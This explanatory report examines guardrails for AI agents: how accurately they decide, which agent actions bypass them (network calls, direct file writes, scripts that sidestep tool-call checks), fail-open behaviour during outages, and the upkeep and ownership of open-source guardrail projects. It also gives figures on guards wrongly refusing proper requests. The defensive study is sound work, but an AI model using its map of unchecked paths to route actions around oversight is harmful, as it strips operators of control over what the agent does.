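A guardrail's written reasons can also reflect how it decided and still be wrong. Pakzad's team found that guardrails which read only text often approved claims they could not verify, and scored identical policies differently in English and Farsi. In the shop, a customer may write that the warehouse has confirmed the return, and a model without access to the warehouse's records must decide whether to believe it. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) had models return a verdict and a short justification for each input and output of two company agents. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right about 70% of the time. Newer models would probably do better,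 but a reader who saw only the justifications would have had to check each one to find the 30% that were wrong.

### Which actions a guardrail checks

Source code shows where a guardrail attaches to an agent, but not how much of the agent's activity passes through that point in a particular company. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) measured this by comparing guardrails' own records with activity observed at the operating-system level.

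One analysis lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a tool call over the network, a file that the agent's program writes directly, or a background process that keeps running after the call has ended. It also defines eight designs, from no guardrail to one inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to the analysis, a simple gateway for network tool calls reliably checks one of the 15 paths, the permission system built into an agent's program checks five, and a kernel-level guardrail could check 13. Five paths bypass every design outside the kernel, so a company can't cover them by combining those designs.

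The researchers then ran a fixed list of 15 actions under each design. A script replayed the actions without a model, so every run was the same. Before each run, the script attempted an action that the rules prohibited and continued only if the guardrail refused it. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what the agent's program actually did. The researchers treated each guardrail's records as unverified claims and accepted a refusal only if the sensor found no trace of the action.

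Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit served as the gateway. Together with the agent program's own permission system, it checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions, which included file writes, direct network connections and access to stored passwords. The researchers also tested ActPlane, a kernel-level guardrail that Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *ActPlane*. It checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. The two arrangements combined would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but the researchers did not run them together.

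The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths. The measurements matched the analysis on those four, but the figures for the other 11 come from analysis alone. An action counts as "checked" if it passed through the guardrail, regardless of what the guardrail decided, so a guardrail that approved every refund would get a perfect score.

### How often the decision is right

To measure how often a guardrail decides correctly, testers need examples with known answers. The easiest examples to write involve forbidden tools, which a list of allowed tools would catch. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, built at Amazon's cloud division, in which every violation uses a permitted tool. If a shop's agent may call `refund_payment`, for example, a list of allowed tools would let through a refund of 900 dollars as well as one of 9. To catch a violation, the guardrail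 has to examine the amount, the customer's record or the circumstances.

The test has 1,374 episodes in simulated business software, half of which contain a violation. It covers ten kinds of policy, including limits on amounts, forbidden hours and actions that need two approvers. A model wrote requests, an agent proposed tool calls, and the system ran the calls and recorded what happened. Human reviewers approved the final labels.

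The researchers trained a guard model by repeating a similar process for ten rounds on separate scenarios. In each round, they fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on equal numbers of violations and proper calls, including some it had misclassified. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for scenario groups included in training and the second is for groups left out.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Proper requests refused |
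|---|---|---|
| Agent that has not seen the policy | 98.5% / 99.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% / 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
| Separate guard model, before training | 19.6% / 17.1% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
| Separate guard model, after training | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |

The trained guard cut successful attacks by 44% and 40% compared with putting the policy in the agent's prompt, and it refused fewer proper requests. However, it refused two to three times as many proper requests as it had before training.

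Mistaken refusals would make up a larger share of all refusals in a shop where violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 refund requests violate the policy, and the guard performs as it did in the familiar scenarios. It would stop about 92 of the violations but also refuse about 740 of the 9,900 proper requests, so nearly nine in ten of its refusals would be mistakes.

Shang and colleagues did not compare their guard with a complete set of written rules. For a limit on amounts, written rules would almost certainly do better, and the researchers used automatic rule checks to help confirm the labels in their test. They intend the guard for policies that exist only in ordinary language. It may do worse on a company's own policies than it did in the test, because the training and test policies came from the same templates. In a small trial outside the original software, training reduced the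 share of violations the guard let through from 20% to 2%, but increased the share of proper calls it wrongly blocked by about 13 percentage points.

### Readable policies with wider coverage

A short rule file is easy to read but covers few situations. Two research projects from 2026 try to broaden what readable policies cover, one to more subjects and the other to more of an agent's actions.

*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) combines a small guard model with a policy that operators can edit. The policy is a tree with 73 end points, each holding the rules for one subject, such as phishing or a particular privacy law. The model chooses a branch at each level, then checks the action against the rules at the end of the path. It correctly classified 93.7% of 7,033 test cases as safe or unsafe, and a full review took about a quarter of a second.

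Operators can edit the tree without retraining the model, but the model does not always follow the edits. When the researchers cut a limit on storing data from 90 days to 30, the model's answer about compliance stayed the same in all six cases where it should have changed. Its separate safe-or-unsafe output did change, but that output also marked six permitted cases as unsafe. When the researchers split a category into more specific ones in another test, the model misclassified all four actions that needed the new categories. By contrast, if the shop's programmer changes 100 to 50 in her Python function, the new limit applies to the next refund.

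The tree also has no effect on what the agent may do. A separate permission check decides that from a default policy and the limits of the user's task, and it requires approval for any action whose "allow" score is below 0.55. Hu and colleagues separated diagnosis from permission so that an agent could, for instance, save a phishing email for an authorised investigation. An operator who edits the tree therefore changes the diagnosis but not what the guardrail blocks, and an auditor cannot determine what it blocks from the tree alone.

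ActPlane's rules control what the agent may do. Each rule specifies an operation, such as running a program or deleting a file, and whether to warn, block the operation or stop the program. It can also include a condition about earlier events and a reason in plain English. One sample rule stops an agent from committing code (saving it to the project's history) unless the tests have passed since the last edit. The Linux kernel enforces the rules, so this one still applies if the agent commits the code through a script it wrote earlier.

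To test ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from the instruction files of real projects and had an agent generate 190 recorded sessions, of which 114 broke a rule. ActPlane reached the right outcome in 75.8% of sessions, compared with 45.3% for pattern matching on tool calls and 48.4% for a language model that judged each call. Its advantage came mostly from catching violations inside scripts and other files. In a Linux build with 100 active rules, it slowed the machine by less than 8.4%.

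The plain-English reasons also helped the agents. When ActPlane detected a violation and gave its reason, the agent went on to comply in 97.7% of cases, compared with 31.4% when ActPlane refused without giving one.

Zheng and colleagues also repeated the whole test with a different language model. They measured agreement between the results on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Pattern matching scored 0.92 and ActPlane 0.85, but the language-model check scored only 0.59. A company that changes the model behind such a check can therefore expect some decisions to change even if its policy stays the same.

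ActPlane wrongly stopped 18 of the 76 sessions that broke no rule, and 17 of those errors came from rules that were too broad. An AI agent had written the rules, and a person could have read and narrowed them. Like a sandbox, the kernel can't check refunds, so a shop using ActPlane would still need its Python function for them. The shop could use ActPlane to limit which programs its agent runs and which services the agent contacts.

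### Failing open and failing closed

The code or settings should also show what happens when a check breaks. The language-model checks in the .NET AgentGuard fail open "so your agent keeps working even if the classifier is down", according to Strathweb. The library first runs the checks that need the least computation, so pattern rules on the user's machine still apply during an outage.

The effect of an outage depends on what the agent does. A retail chain that handles 10,000 refunds a day averages about 417 an hour. If the language model is down for an hour and its check fails open, the chain may pay out 417 refunds without checking them against its policy. Most will be proper, but the chain may struggle to recover the rest. If the check fails closed, 417 customers wait. The chain could also send every refund to its staff during the outage, which would take about 21 hours of work at three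 minutes each.

For refunds, failing closed is usually the better choice, because a late refund is easier to correct than a wrong one. A filter that keeps a chatbot on the subject of cameras can reasonably fail open. If failing closed stops work too often, somebody may switch the guardrail off and forget to turn it back on.

Instead of relying on the documentation, auditors can disconnect the model in a test copy of the system, request a refund that the guardrail should stop, and see whether the refund goes through.

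### What a decision log should hold

To reproduce a decision months later, an auditor needs a record of the information the guardrail had at the time. The table shows what a useful entry for the camera refund might contain.

| Field | Entry | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Time, agent and session | 4 December 2026, 10:32; refund agent; session 5512 | When the customer contacted the shop |
| Tool and arguments | `refund_payment`, 900 dollars, order 20817 | The customer's purchases and finances |
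| Facts the check used | Price paid: 900 dollars | Order history or private messages |
| Version of the rules or model | Hash of the rule file | Very little |
| Result and reason | Ask: refund above 100 dollars | The shop's limits |
| Errors | None | Details of the shop's systems |
| Human decision | Approved by employee 14 at 10:41 | An employee's work record |
| Outcome | Payment provider confirmed 900 dollars | Payment details |

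For a guard model, the entry should also give the score and the threshold. Without the errors field, an approval from a check that failed open looks exactly like a normal approval.

Logs from coding agents can be more sensitive, since the commands they run may contain passwords, and LiteLLM's gateway has already exposed keys through its logs. Hu and colleagues note that real deployments of their guardrail would need to store as little data as possible and restrict who can read it. But storing less can make decisions harder to reproduce. A written rule needs only a few fields, so the shop can leave out the customer's message. A guard model's score depends on the exact text, so the shop can't rerun the decision unless it keeps the whole message. A reasonable compromise is to delete full messages after a month or so and keep the short entries for longer.

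A log also omits actions that never reached the guardrail. The shop can look for them by comparing the log with its payment provider's statement. A refund that appears on the statement but not in the log never went through the guardrail.

### Proving the code and choosing the policy

Tests cover only some of the calls an agent might make, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them. The shop's programmer might want to prove that whenever her function returns "allow", the tool is `refund_payment` and the amount is at most 100 dollars and no more than the customer paid. Only one line returns "allow", and Python reaches it only if the tool's name matches and the amount is not above the price paid or above 100. This proves the claim as long as both amounts are ordinary numbers, which another part of the program would have to check.

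Proofs about larger programs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), but nobody has to read them to trust them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program that experts have already verified checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, so it doesn't matter if the AI makes mistakes along the way.

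According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs built from the libraries will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of one kind of computer. Such a proof would be valuable for a guardrail, because a check that never crashes has fewer occasions to fail open or closed. It would not show that the guardrail makes the right decisions, such as which refunds to approve.

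Small guardrails have less of an advantage in formal verification than they did when people had to write the proofs, because AI can now handle far larger programs. They still have an advantage in the specification, the exact statement of what the code should do, because a person has to read and agree with it. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that choosing the specification and the assumptions has become the hard part now that proofs are easier to produce. Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

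A proof can't show whether 100 dollars is the right limit, or whether the shop should treat store credit like a refund. AI can't yet reliably answer such questions from a company's documents either. Kholkar and Ahuja asked several models to find the security rules in the design documents of two company systems. The best, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the rules that security engineers had identified for a human-resources system and 19% of those for a security team's system. Newer models may find more, but not rules that nobody wrote down. If the shop loses most of its money to false claims for 90 dollars, the function that the programmer proved correct will still approve them all, because they are under the limit.

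## Maintenance by individuals and small teams

A guardrail that works when it is released can later make wrong decisions even if its code hasn't changed. A payment provider may rename a function the guardrail checks for, such as `refund_payment`, or attackers may find wording that the guardrail's patterns don't match. Someone has to notice, fix the code and publish a new version, and many free guardrails have only one maintainer.

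### Work that continues after release

Much of the work comes from changes in other people's software. NVIDIA's *Releases* records that version 0.19.0 of NeMo Guardrails added support for LangChain 1.x, a new generation of the agent framework, after many users asked for it. A guardrail that connects to eight frameworks needs updates like this for each one. New versions of Python create similar work. In 2024 a user asked the developers of LLM Guard, Protect AI's set of input and output scanners, about support for Python 3.12. LLM Guard's last release still excludes Python 3.13 and later.

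Trained models need more upkeep than rules. Ecosyste.ms' *protectai/llm-guard issues and pull requests* lists a request to add German support to the model LLM Guard uses to detect prompt injection. Someone maintaining written rules could add some German phrases in an afternoon, but a model's developers have to collect German examples, retrain the model and check that it still works in English. The list also includes an automated proposal to raise the newest PyTorch version that LLM Guard accepts from 2.3.0 to 2.3.1.

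*LLM Guard Is Archived*, by Ben at the security company Grepture, points out that if nobody updates a scanner for leaked passwords and keys, it will miss every new key format.

| Work | What causes it | In a small rule-based package |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | New versions of Python, agent frameworks and tool formats | Still necessary, but less of it |
| Detection patterns | New key formats and attacks | Necessary only if the rules look for them |
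| Models | New attacks and languages | None |
| Dependency updates | Security fixes and new versions | Almost none |
| False alarms | Users report that it blocks proper actions | Still necessary, but easy to reproduce |
| Vulnerability reports | Flaws in the guardrail itself | Still necessary, with less code to examine |
| Releases | Every correction | Still necessary, including protection of the publishing account |

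How much maintenance a package like *obex* needs depends on what its rules describe. A shop's 100-dollar limit changes only when the shop changes its policy, so a guardrail that enforces such limits might need a few hours of work a year. Rules that describe attackers' methods need updating whenever those methods change.

*Aigis*, from the GitHub account killertcell428, is a rule-based guardrail whose core needs no other packages, but it has taken a lot of work. Its developer published 21 small releases with about 60 new detectors in eight days of May 2026. Some look for techniques, such as hiding text in invisible characters, and others look for particular malicious packages, including the guardrails-ai release from that month. Users who installed *Aigis* in April and never upgraded don't have these detectors.

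Each new detector can also cause false alarms. Suppose each of the 60 wrongly flags one harmless tool call in 10,000, and their mistakes are independent. Together they would flag about 0.6% of harmless calls, or 60 a day for an agent that makes 10,000 such calls daily. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take a person three hours. *Aigis* flagged none of the 26 harmless inputs in its own benchmark, but with so few inputs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 11%.

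### The end of LLM Guard

LLM Guard was one of the best-known free guardrails when its owner stopped maintaining it. It had 15 scanners for prompts and 20 for models' responses, and about 3,200 stars on GitHub. Its profile on beam, a site that tracks AI projects, lists 24 contributors (*protectai/llm-guard*). Early in the project, Oleksandr Yaremchuk, one of its creators, told Help Net Security that the team wanted it to become the market's preferred open-source security toolkit.

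Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, announced in April 2025 that it would buy Protect AI and completed the purchase in July. The last release of LLM Guard, version 0.3.16, came out on 19 May 2025, according to pepy.tech's *llm-guard*, citing PyPI data. The repository was updated as late as 15 December 2025 and had 37 open issues, according to dev.co's *llm-guard*, but no further release followed.

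Protect AI archived the repository on 9 July 2026, nearly 14 months after the last release. The Agent Security Index and Ben both give this date. In *LLM Guard*, a review updated in October, Cankurt reports that Protect AI says it no longer maintains the toolkit or its models on Hugging Face. Ben attributes the decision to a change of priorities after the purchase. That is plausible, but the order of events doesn't prove it, and Grepture sells a competing product.

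People can still install LLM Guard. PyPI recorded 266,751 downloads in one 30-day period after the last release, similar to the monthly figure for Guardrails AI, though automated tests probably account for many of them. Over three months, about 39% of downloads were of versions older than 0.3.16, so many users lacked even the fixes that Protect AI had published. The package's PyPI page, Protect AI's *LLM Guard*, still describes its developers as "constantly improving and updating" the project. PyPI takes this text from the latest release, so it will not change until somebody publishes a new one.

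Some parts of an archived guardrail stay effective longer than others. LLM Guard's pattern for detecting card numbers works as well as it did in 2025. Its model for detecting prompt injection still runs, but attackers have had more than a year to find wording that gets past it. When developers fix a flaw in a package that LLM Guard needs, users have to check whether LLM Guard works with the corrected version and, if it doesn't, change LLM Guard's code themselves.

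### The fork and the limits of the licence

One developer has continued LLM Guard, as its MIT licence allows, in a fork called LLM Guard Rails. The PyPI page *LLM Guard Rails* lists updates to two dependencies with known vulnerabilities, three bug fixes, a new scanner, and support for Python 3.13 and 3.14. One of the vulnerabilities has a 2026 identifier, so the developer was still working on the fork well after Protect AI's last release of LLM Guard.

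The licence does not give the developer the right to publish under the name `llm-guard` on PyPI. A company's update tool looks for newer versions under that name, so it will never propose the fork. He planned to call his package `llm-guardrails`, but PyPI shows that someone with a Lasso Security address had registered that name by April 2025. On the page for the fork's version 0.3.17, he still promised the unavailable name and told users to run `pip install llm-guard`, which installs the abandoned original. The page for version 0.3.18 gives the correct command, `pip install llm-guardrails-maintained`.

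Registries can transfer an abandoned name to a new maintainer, but Andrew Nesbitt notes in *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* that this routinely takes longer than forking and renaming the project. A faster process would be dangerous, because whoever receives a name can send code to everyone who installs the package. In 2018 the developer of event-stream, an npm package, handed it to a volunteer who had asked for it. The volunteer then used it to distribute code that stole from cryptocurrency wallets.

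A fork also starts without the people who know how the original works. Anyone can copy LLM Guard's models from Hugging Face, but retraining them takes suitable examples, computing power and knowledge of how Protect AI trained them. The fork's list of changes includes no retrained models, so its users get newer code but the old detection models.

It is unclear whether the fork is still active. Its latest version appears to be 0.3.18, released from one individual's account. The package's name would still include the word "maintained" even if he stopped working on it. A company that wants to depend on the fork should check for recent releases and replies to bug reports, and be prepared to take over the code.

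A programmer could take over maintenance of a package the size of *obex* much more easily, because she would have far less code to learn and no models to retrain. With LLM Guard, she would have to maintain 35 scanners and the packages that run them. Ben suggests that she first list the scanners her company uses, since most teams run only about four.

Moving to another guardrail has its own risks. Cankurt recommends NeMo Guardrails or Guardrails AI. According to pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails*, NVIDIA released version 0.25.0 of NeMo Guardrails on 19 November 2026. Guardrails AI has been less active. In October, beam's *Is guardrails-ai/guardrails still actively maintained?* (2026) rated it "stalling", with its last code change on 26 August. Established projects commonly go a month or two without code changes, but Guardrails AI is getting a new owner, so users have reason to watch it.

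### Vigil and projects that end without notice

Development of Vigil, a free scanner for prompt injection, stopped without such an announcement. RepositoryStats' *deadbits/vigil-llm* dates its last release to 31 December 2023, and Ecosyste.ms' *deadbits/vigil-llm* records the last change to its code on 31 January 2024. In November 2026 the Agent Security Index still dated the last change to January 2024, ten months before Anthropic published MCP.

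Vigil's introduction describes it as alpha software for research and refers businesses to a commercial product from the company where its author then worked. Development had stopped by early 2025, but the repository was not archived, had 16 open bug reports and still accepted new ones. A developer would have had to check the date of the last change to realise that the project was inactive.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which runs a voluntary badge scheme for open-source projects, asks maintainers to announce when they stop maintaining a project. Its badge entry for *Aigis* includes the scheme's suggestions for doing this, such as archiving the repository or putting "DEPRECATED" at the top of its introduction. Protect AI eventually archived its repository.

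Many users need a clear warning when a package is abandoned. Miller and colleagues studied all widely used packages on npm and found that abandonment was common. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) reports their finding that it directly exposed hundreds of thousands of projects, most of which never removed or replaced the abandoned package. Projects removed packages significantly faster when the maintainers had announced that they were stopping. The announcements may not be the whole reason, since maintainers who make them may also be more likely to suggest a replacement. But an announcement takes only a few minutes, so it is worth making even if the effect is smaller than it looks.

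### How many projects have one maintainer

In August 2025 Josh Bressers, who writes about open-source security, examined data on 11.8 million projects in the ecosyste.ms catalogue. About 7 million had a single maintainer. Another 4 million had no maintainer count, so about nine in ten projects with a known count had only one.

Many of those projects could be experiments that nobody uses, so Bressers looked at npm packages with more than a million downloads in a month. Roughly half of these packages, which numbered about 13,000, had one maintainer. The share was much lower only among the ten packages with more than a billion downloads, one of which had a single maintainer.

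The npm figures show that popularity doesn't guarantee a second maintainer, but they don't show that half of all important software is at risk. Automated systems inflate download counts, and some popular npm packages are a few lines long and need almost no work. npm also counts the accounts that can publish a package, not the people who write its code. If five developers share the work but only one can publish, the package counts as having one maintainer. This is still a weakness, because if that developer disappears, the other four can fix a flaw but can't release the fix under the same package name.

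Bressers reports similar patterns in other registries but gives no separate figures for guardrails. He found that about 900,000 people maintain the 4 million single-maintainer packages on npm, an average of more than four each. When one of them leaves, several packages can lose their only maintainer.

### The chance that somebody stays

Suppose each maintainer has a 25% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that a single maintainer is still there after three years is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.42. If a project has three maintainers who decide independently, the chance that at least one remains is:

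1 − (1 − 0.422)³ = 0.81

By this calculation, adding two people nearly doubles the project's chance of still having a maintainer. The calculation assumes that any of the three can do the whole job. If only one of them can publish releases, the chance that the project can still publish under its own name is again 0.42, unless that person hands over the account before leaving.

The calculation also fails if all three work for the same company. Suppose the company has a 20% chance of ending the project in any year, and its employees stop work when it does. The chance that the company continues the project for three years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51. Multiplying this by 0.81 gives a 0.41 chance that someone is still maintaining the project.

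| | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One independent maintainer | 75% | 42% | 24% |
| At least one of three independent maintainers | 98% | 81% | 56% |
| At least one of three employees, if the company may end the project | 79% | 41% | 18% |

With these invented rates, a project maintained by three employees of one company is no more likely to still be maintained after three years than one maintained by a single volunteer. The model leaves out the company's ability to hire replacements, but replacements don't help once the company has decided to stop. LLM Guard had 24 contributors, but one owner's decision stopped the project. If each contributor had been a maintainer with an independent 25% chance of leaving each year, the chance that all of them would leave within three years would have been about two in a million.

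Volunteers' departures aren't fully independent either. When one of three leaves, the other two have more work, which makes them more likely to leave. A project comes closest to the independent case if its maintainers have different employers, each can publish releases, and each understands the whole program. The last condition is much easier to meet for a program of a thousand lines than for one as large as LLM Guard.

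### AI and the maintainer's workload

Coding agents have made much of this work easier. A maintainer can have one adapt a guardrail to a new version of a framework, write tests for it, or look for attacks that its rules miss. *Aigis* automates this search with an "adversarial loop" that generates attacks, records the ones that get through, writes rules to stop them, and repeats. This helps explain how a small project could add about 60 detectors in eight days.

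The loop can prepare *Aigis* only for attacks that the loop itself generates. In the project's own benchmark, *Aigis* detected 144 of 154 attacks, and killertcell428 warns that a skilled attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually get past it. Someone also has to decide whether each new rule is worth the false alarms it causes. At the pace of those eight days, that meant judging seven or eight detectors a day.

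AI also brings maintainers more work, because it makes plausible reports and contributions easy to write. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download program curl, ended its cash rewards for vulnerability reports in January 2026 after AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist had taken up much of his team's time. A few months earlier, other people using AI tools had found dozens of real bugs in curl. False reports can look as convincing as real ones until someone checks them.

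Faster corrections may not make up for the extra time spent checking reports. Suppose a maintainer receives six vulnerability reports a month, two of which are real. If each report takes half an hour to check and each real flaw takes four hours to correct, the work takes 11 hours. If AI reduces each correction to one hour but raises the number of reports to 30, of which two are still real, the work takes 17 hours, including 15 for checking. If the extra reports include more real flaws, the total rises further, although correcting those flaws makes users safer.

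Maintainers of rule-based guardrails can pass much of the checking to the people who send reports by requiring each report to include the rules, the tool call and the decision the sender thinks is correct. A program can then run the call and discard the report if the guardrail already makes that decision. A person still has to judge whether the sender is right. With a guard model, a test can confirm that a message gets the wrong score, but the maintainer may have to retrain the model to correct it, and retraining can cause new mistakes on other messages.

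A researcher who finds a flaw in an abandoned guardrail has no maintainer to report it to. In *Weekend at Bernie's* (2026), Nesbitt set out to count the heavily used packages that nobody maintains, because AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities are changing how often anyone checks. Attackers can use the same tools and have no reason to report what they find. A company that still runs LLM Guard could have a coding agent fix its copy, so keeping a private fork takes much less work than it used to. Its programmers would still have to learn of the flaw and test the fix, and other users wouldn't receive it unless the company published it.

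AI can also make it harder to tell whether a person still maintains a project. Nesbitt describes projects in which bots make every recent change, and says scheduled coding agents can now keep a project looking busy without a human reading anything. Ratings based on recent activity can't detect this. In its OpenSSF entry, the *Aigis* project cites its releases and an automatic improvement loop as evidence of active maintenance. New detectors are useful to its users, but OpenSSF's minimum standard is that a project should try to respond to significant problems and vulnerability reports. A company can check this before relying on a guardrail by reading how the maintainer handled the last serious report.

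## Funding and control of the projects

A maintainer who spends 17 hours a month on vulnerability reports and fixes for a guardrail works about 200 hours a year on them. At 60 dollars an hour, that work is worth about 12,000 dollars. She may be unpaid or paid, and whoever pays her usually gets a say in what the project releases.

### Five ways to support a free guardrail

| Support | Who pays | Who decides what to release | What users risk | When the money stops |
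|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid work | The author, in time | The author | The author loses interest or falls ill | There was none, but fixes stop when the author's free time does |
| Donations and grants | Users, charities or governments | The maintainers, within the terms of a grant | Funders may prefer new features to upkeep | The maintainers work unpaid or leave |
| Open core | Customers of the paid edition, and often investors | The company | New features may appear only in the paid edition | The company closes, finds a buyer or changes the licence |
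| Platform company | Customers of its other products | The company | The tool may work best with the company's own products | The company moves its engineers to other work |
| Foundation | Member companies, through fees and staff time | Usually a committee of maintainers | Most of the engineers may come from one member | The name and accounts are safe, but somebody still has to do the work |

Projects often move from one kind of support to another. Ian Webster wrote Promptfoo on nights and weekends while he worked at the chat company Discord, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. Promptfoo is a testing tool, not a guardrail, and attacks an AI application so that developers can find weaknesses before release. Webster and Michael D'Angelo launched it commercially in 2024, and investors put in about $23.4 million before OpenAI agreed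 to buy the company in 2026. Venture investors expect to get their money back through a sale or large profits, so a free tool they fund has a good chance of changing owners within a few years.

Open core is common among tools for securing agents. The Agent Security Index's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) found that 37 of 83 tools had an open-source edition, and 16 of those 37 also had a commercial offer. One tool's MIT licence covers everything except directories named `ee`, a common label for an enterprise edition. This shows users which code is currently free, but they can't tell from it which features the company will charge for later.

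The company can also put later versions under stricter terms. HashiCorp did this in 2023 with Terraform, a widely used program for setting up cloud servers, when it replaced an open-source licence with the Business Source License. Other companies forked the last open version as OpenTofu and placed it with the Linux Foundation. Users of a small guardrail could fork its last open version with far less effort.

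A platform company pays for a free guardrail because it helps sell other products. In May 2026 NVIDIA reduced NeMo Guardrails' reliance on LangChain because many customers had asked for this, according to release notes reproduced on GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026). NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.1 also include a fix for reading answers from Nemotron 3.5, one of NVIDIA's own models. People who use other companies' models also benefit from the work NVIDIA pays for, but they can't expect NVIDIA to put their problems first.

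### Guardian Runtime's licence key

*Guardian Runtime*, a small proxy that screens prompts on the user's machine, began as a commercial product. Its first version, released on 1 June 2026, was under Apache 2.0, but its description included an instruction to sign up for a licence key. A free key allowed 500 checks a month, while $10 a month bought 10,000 and $30 bought 100,000.

The program was to keep a count of checks in a file on the user's machine. Once a day it would send the key and the count to the vendor's server, which would reply with whether the key was valid and how many checks the plan allowed. The message would contain no prompts, and users could read the code to confirm this. If the server was down, the program would keep working.

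Probably no one ever paid for *Guardian Runtime*, since the description of an earlier version scheduled the key server and billing for October. Version 0.2.0, released a day later, made the key optional and moved paid plans to September. Version 1.0.3, from 4 June, was under the MIT licence and advertised no sign-up and no tracking. PyPI's *recent updates for guardian-runtime* (2026) lists 22 releases between 1 and 6 June, so the vendor dropped the key and changed the licence within days. People who have the two earlier versions may still use them under Apache 2.0.

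Under the abandoned metering plan, a retail chain's agent that made one check for each of its 10,000 daily refunds would use up the free allowance in 72 minutes. The program would then apply a "soft block" and return a prompt to upgrade. It is unclear from the description whether the agent's request would go ahead unchecked or stop. In either case, a self-contained guardrail could fail because of an unpaid bill as well as a technical fault.

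Users would also have depended on the vendor staying in business, because nobody could have renewed the keys if it closed. An expired key would have worked for seven more days, after which the program would have blocked. Only the largest customers would have received a version that never contacted the server. The vendor could also have seen from the daily count how busy each customer's agents were.

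Metering is an unreliable source of income for a program under a permissive licence, because the licence lets anyone remove the code that checks a user's key and share the result. A vendor can charge more reliably for things that aren't in the code, such as support or a hosted dashboard. Charging can also bring legal duties that a hobby project doesn't have.

NeMo Guardrails sends NVIDIA anonymous usage data that is unrelated to payment. NVIDIA documents which data it collects, and users can turn this off with one setting.

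### The sales of Promptfoo and Guardrails AI

On 9 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies' agents. It also committed to continuing the open-source project. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo also promised that the tool would keep supporting many model providers. This promise matters because developers use Promptfoo to test models from OpenAI's competitors, and OpenAI could let support for Claude or Gemini fall behind without changing the licence.

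OpenAI has so far kept the promise about open source. In April, Promptfoo described itself on GitHub as part of OpenAI and still under the MIT licence. The Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) recorded the same licence in November, along with a release on 25 October and a code change on 9 November, eight months after the announcement. The free edition allows up to 10,000 probes, or test attacks, a month. The limit presumably applies only to attacks run through the company's servers, since the MIT licence does not limit how much people can use the code.

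Harvey, which bought Guardrails AI, announced on 9 September that the founders, Shreya Rajpal and Zayd Simjee, would join its product and engineering organisation with their team and start immediately on Harvey's own AI work. Harvey praised the guardrail framework and planned to use the team's knowledge in every agent it sells, but it did not commit to maintaining the open-source project.

Before the sale, Guardrails AI released new versions often. The releasealert.dev page *guardrails-ai/guardrails* lists 84 releases, about one every 13 days. The last code change that beam recorded in October came two weeks before Harvey's announcement. It is unclear whether work has resumed or whether Harvey will keep Apache 2.0 for new versions.

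The two buyers also have different reasons to maintain the projects they bought. OpenAI wants companies in many industries to trust agents, and a popular free testing tool helps with that. Harvey sells to law firms, so it gains little when businesses in other industries use Guardrails AI. But Harvey's own agents need guardrails, so it may keep improving the framework for its own use and publish the results.

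Users of either tool could start a fork if its owner stopped developing it. Promptfoo has had more than 248 contributors and Guardrails AI 79, so some people outside the two companies probably know parts of the code. A fork would lack the original team, which at Promptfoo had grown to 23 people.

### The count of acquired tools

On 20 November, the Agent Security Index's *Find the right tool to secure your AI agents* (2026) listed 28 of its 102 tools (27%) as "acquired or parent-owned". Some of the 28 are commercial products still sold under new names. Check Point, for example, now sells Lakera Guard as Check Point AI Guardrails. The figure therefore doesn't show how many tools have been abandoned by their owners.

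The index's October report describes an earlier count in which 23 of 83 tools had an acquisition record. Six of the 23 deals had been announced but not completed. Two entries, LLM Guard and the commercial product Prisma AIRS, came from the same purchase of Protect AI. The acquisition label is also broader than its name suggests, since the Agent Security Index's *MCP gateways & scanners* (2026) applies it to agentgateway, a proxy hosted by a foundation.

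A change of owner does not reliably predict whether a project's development will continue. LLM Guard and Promptfoo both changed owners, but LLM Guard is archived while Promptfoo is active. Vigil is not labeled as acquired, yet its development also stopped. NVIDIA still owns NeMo Guardrails and regularly releases new versions.

Most of the deals are also too recent to judge. Fourteen of the 23 acquisition records date from 2026, and Protect AI archived LLM Guard about a year after its sale closed. If other buyers take as long to decide, the results of the 2026 deals will appear in 2027. A useful study would compare each tool's releases and replies to vulnerability reports in the year before and the year after a sale. It would also need a group of similar tools that were not sold, because development stops on many of those too.

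### Corporate and foundation ownership

A foundation can hold a project's name, website and publishing accounts on behalf of everyone who works on it, so no single company can close the project or change its terms. But foundations seldom employ many programmers, so most of the work comes from member companies and volunteers. If one company supplies nine of a project's ten engineers and withdraws them, the project loses most of the people who know its code.

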